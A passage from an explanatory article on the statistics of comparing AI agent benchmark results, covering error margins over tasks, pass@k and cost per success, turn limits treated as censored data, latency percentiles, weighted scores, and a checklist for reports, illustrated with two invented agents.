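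Wang also criticises error margins that reflect only the variation between runs, including those published for Terminal-Bench. Readers can use such a margin to judge whether the ranking would hold if the same tasks were rerun, but a buyer who has other work for the agent also needs to know whether it would hold on different tasks.

Tasks can also be related. Suppose the 16 tasks that only A completed all came from one software project. Without that project, B would lead by 64% to 56%. The company should therefore resample whole projects instead of single tasks. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, where 9,622 questions covered only 588 passages. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can do these calculations, but many testers still skip them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding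 that typical published standard errors are 40% to 60% too small.

### Three runs for one agent and one for another

In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 30 security challenges that require breaking into a practice website and retrieving hidden text. They ran their own agents three times per challenge, but Claude Code only once, because their usage limit allowed about three challenges a day. Claude Code and all three of their GPT-5 agents each solved 19 of the 30 challenges.

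The paper counts a task as solved by one of its own agents if at least one of three runs succeeded. Those three agents succeeded in 45, 50 and 53 of their 90 runs each, or 50% to 59%. Claude Code had only one run per task and succeeded 63% of the time, so the tie in tasks solved comes from the other agents' two extra attempts. This doesn't prove that Claude Code was better, because its 30 runs give an interval of 46% to 81% and it used a different model.

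The same rule would erase A's lead. B passed 64 tasks at least once. If the company had run A only once per task, A would have passed 63 and appeared slightly behind. If a task counts only when all three runs succeed, A leads by 63 tasks to 49.

### Equal limits and many comparisons

Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks*, used a fairer design. Their 35 tasks each require an agent to install an analysis tool and use it on a real software project. They tested four agents with four models each. Every run had the same limits of 120 cycles, $2 and five hours, and a run that reached any of them counted as a failure.

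To compare the agents' own claims of success, they used McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which two agents got different results. A similar count for the invented agents gives 21 tasks on which A did better, 17 on which B did better and 62 ties. If a coin toss decided each of the 38 untied tasks, a split at least this uneven would occur about 63% of the time. This count is weaker evidence than the paired interval because it ignores the size of each win. Most of A's wins were 3–0, and most of B's were 1–0.

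Bouzenia and colleagues made 12 such comparisons. If all the agents were equally good and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

They therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of the 12 p-values to be below 0.05 / 12, the next smallest to be below 0.05 / 11, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that fails.

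The paper's test of manually verified success is less careful. It treats each agent's 140 results as independent, although they come from running four models on the same 35 tasks. The paper acknowledges that the tasks are also related, because they share tools and projects. The new agent's average success rate was 79%, against 57% for the next best. With only 35 independent results per agent, the margin of error on that 22-point lead would be about 21 points. The new agent is probably better, but the published p-value of less than 0.001 overstates the evidence.

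### Cost per success

A's runs cost $0.90 each and B's $0.60. Dividing both the total cost and the number of successes by the number of runs gives a useful identity:

cost per success = total cost / successes = cost per run / success rate

For A this is 0.90 / 0.63 = $1.43, and for B it is 0.60 / 0.54 = $1.11. In *SkillJuror*, leaving out the cost of failed runs or changing the denominator gives quite different pictures of the same runs:

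| Instructions | Cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.60 | $0.53 | $2.05 |
| One long file | $0.54 | $0.50 | $1.28 |
| Short file with links | $0.61 | $0.50 | $1.31 |

Running the agent without instructions costs a cent less per run than using the linked files, but 56% more per success. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap for an agent that writes mathematical proofs. On five open problems, the agent had a success rate of 82.5%, at an average cost of $121 counting only successful attempts, or $138 including failures.

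Cost per success is often read as the price of retrying until the agent succeeds. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives it that way for a single problem. If each attempt costs c and succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1 / p attempts on average, so its average cost is c / p.

For a whole set of tasks, this works only if every task has the same chance of success. B fails 46 tasks on its first run, on average. If a second run had a 54% chance on each of them, it would rescue 25. In the data, it would rescue only five, because B almost never passes most of the others. A second run by A would rescue none. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) therefore gives each problem its own probability pᵢ when it calculates pass@k:

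pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

Suppose the company allows up to three attempts per task and stops at the first success. If every run costs the agent's average, B needs 187 runs to complete 64 tasks, at $1.75 per completed task. A needs 174 runs to complete 63, at $2.49 per completed task. Both figures are well above the cost per success. Without a limit on retries, the cost of a task the agent can never complete would be infinite. Erol and colleagues avoid this by comparing the agent with a human expert and using whichever is cheaper for each problem.

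Retrying also requires someone to recognise a success. If a person has to check every run at a cost of v, the cost per success becomes (c + v) / p. B is then cheaper only if each check costs less than $1.20, or 72 seconds of work at $60 an hour.

Failed runs can also do damage, such as a wrong refund or a deleted file. If each failure costs h to repair, then:

cost per success, including harm = (c + (1 − p) × h) / p

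The break-even is again $1.20. Above that, A is the cheaper agent per success, despite its higher price per run.

### Turns averaged over successful runs

If the company compares efficiency by averaging turns over each agent's successful runs, A will look less efficient than B because it completed long tasks that B never did. A averages 20.5 turns and B 17.0, but A's average includes 48 successful runs on those tasks. If A had failed them too, its average would have dropped to 13.9, and it would have looked more efficient than B.

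A fairer comparison uses only successful runs on the 47 tasks that both agents passed at least once. Averaging those runs within each task, and then across tasks, gives 13.9 turns for A and 16.6 for B. Moalla and colleagues similarly compared costs only on the five problems that all three of their systems had solved at least once. These shared tasks are mostly easy, though, so the company still needs the average over all runs to plan for the hard ones.

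In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) report cost only for completed runs, arguing that averaging a failed run with a successful one describes neither. This is reasonable in their study because every run had the same task, a series of six operations on a code repository, so successful runs couldn't differ in difficulty. They report the cost of failed runs separately. The median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, compared with 81,510 for the median completed run, so a budget based only on completed runs would have been far too low.

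### Runs stopped at a limit

Agent B averaged 29.8 turns over all runs, close to A's 29.7, but B's figure is too low because 48 of its runs stopped at 60 turns without finishing. Nobody knows how many turns those runs would have needed. If each had needed 90, B's average would be 34.6. Excluding them would make the comparison worse, because they are B's longest runs and its average would fall to 24.0.

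Statisticians call such values censored, because the true number is known only to be at least 60. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses standard methods for censored values. It records the step at which an agent first makes a claim that ends the episode, and treats agents that never do so within 20 steps as censored. It then reports a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share still going after each step, and a restricted mean, which is the average number of steps counted up to the limit. The figures of 29.7 and 29.8 turns are valid as restricted means, provided the company labels them "turns used, up to 60".

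A curve of successes is more informative here. This table shows the share of all runs that had succeeded by a given turn:

| Turn | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42% | 42% |
| 20 | 42% | 49% |
| 30 | 47% | 54% |
| 40 | 63% | 54% |
| 60 | 63% | 54% |

With a limit of 20 or 30 turns, B would have led by seven points. A limit above 60 might also have helped B, since some of its stopped runs could have succeeded. A run that fails before the limit has already ended, so it stays in the table as a failure and doesn't count as censored.

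Terminal-Bench and Artificial Analysis score stopped runs differently, and the choice of rule affects some harnesses more than others. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which stops agents after five hours, the share of stopped runs ranged from 0.3% to 5.7% among the harnesses that had any.

### Mean, median and slow runs

A takes 30 seconds per turn and B takes 20. In 18 of B's longest runs, the model provider also stalled for 90 minutes.

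| Time until the run ended | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.9 min | 15.3 min |
| Median | 20 min | 10 min |
| 95th percentile | 25 min | 110 min |

The agents are about equally fast by mean run time. The median, which half of the runs don't exceed, is twice as long for A. B's occasional long delays show up in the 95th percentile, which 95% of runs don't exceed. A user who waits for the result would probably prefer B on most days, while a company with a one-hour deadline should choose A. The mean is still useful for estimating how many machine-hours a batch of runs will take.

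Percentiles can miss slow runs too. If the provider had stalled 12 of B's runs instead of 18, the 95th percentile would have been 20 minutes, so the company should also report the longest run. It should alternate runs of A and B as well. Otherwise all 18 delays might come from one outage while B was running, and the company would learn little about how often B is slow.

Moon reports that, in single model calls, Claude Sonnet 5 at its default setting and Claude Fable 5 had almost the same median response time, 17.1 and 17.8 seconds, but Fable 5's 95th percentile was 226 seconds. These figures cover only 20 calls per model, so the 95th percentile depends on the slowest one or two. For costs, Moon planned to report a 95th percentile only with at least 20 separate problems and a 99th only with at least 100.

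### Should one score decide?

A completes more tasks and B costs less, so both are on the Pareto frontier and the buyer still has to choose between them. A weighted score would settle that choice. Erol and colleagues argue for combining success and cost because users care about the value they get for their money, and with separate figures they have to work that out themselves.

The trouble is that a weighted score can depend on arbitrary choices. Suppose a reviewer gives completion a weight of 60%, cost per run 20% and tool errors 20%, and awards the better agent 100 points on each measure. The other agent gets points in proportion. A's tool error rate is twice B's, so A gets 50 points for it:

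A: 0.6 × 100 + 0.2 × 66.7 + 0.2 × 50 = 83.3

B: 0.6 × 85.7 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.4

If the reviewer scores the share of tool calls that succeed (90% for A and 95% for B) instead of the share that fail, A gets 94.7 points on that measure and wins by 92.3 to 91.4, even though the agents and weights are the same. Adding a third agent that costs six cents per run would increase A's lead from 0.9 points to 6.9, because the cost scores of both A and B would fall.

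A score in money avoids these problems. If a completed task is worth V and a failed run causes harm h, then:

net value per run = p × V − c − (1 − p) × h

A has the higher net value when V + h is more than $3.33. For tasks worth $10, with harmless failures, A's net value is $5.40 per run and B's is $4.80, even though B costs less per success. Cost per success would be the right measure if the company had a fixed budget and an unlimited supply of similar tasks. If it has 100 particular tasks to complete, A's extra successes are worth paying for.

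Even this score doesn't show the uncertainty about A's lead. If the true lead were two points instead of nine, V + h would have to exceed $15. The best solution is to publish the measures separately, as *SkillJuror* does, so each buyer can combine them using their own values for V and h.

### What a report must state

To let readers check a comparison between two agents, a report must state:

- the exact model, harness and settings of each agent, the dates of the runs, and the machines' resource settings;
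- the number of tasks, how the testers chose them, which ones are related, and how many times each agent ran each task;
- the rule for success, and how it treats crashes, refusals and missing records;
- both completion rates and the paired difference, with an interval based on tasks, and the number of comparisons made;
- the definition of a failed tool call and the total number of calls;
- the total cost including failed runs, the prices used, and any checking or repair costs left out;
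- which tasks and runs each average covers;
- every limit on turns, time or money, and how many of each agent's runs reached it;
- the median, 95th percentile and longest time;
- the weights and scales behind any combined score;
- a file with one row per run, so that readers can recalculate the results.
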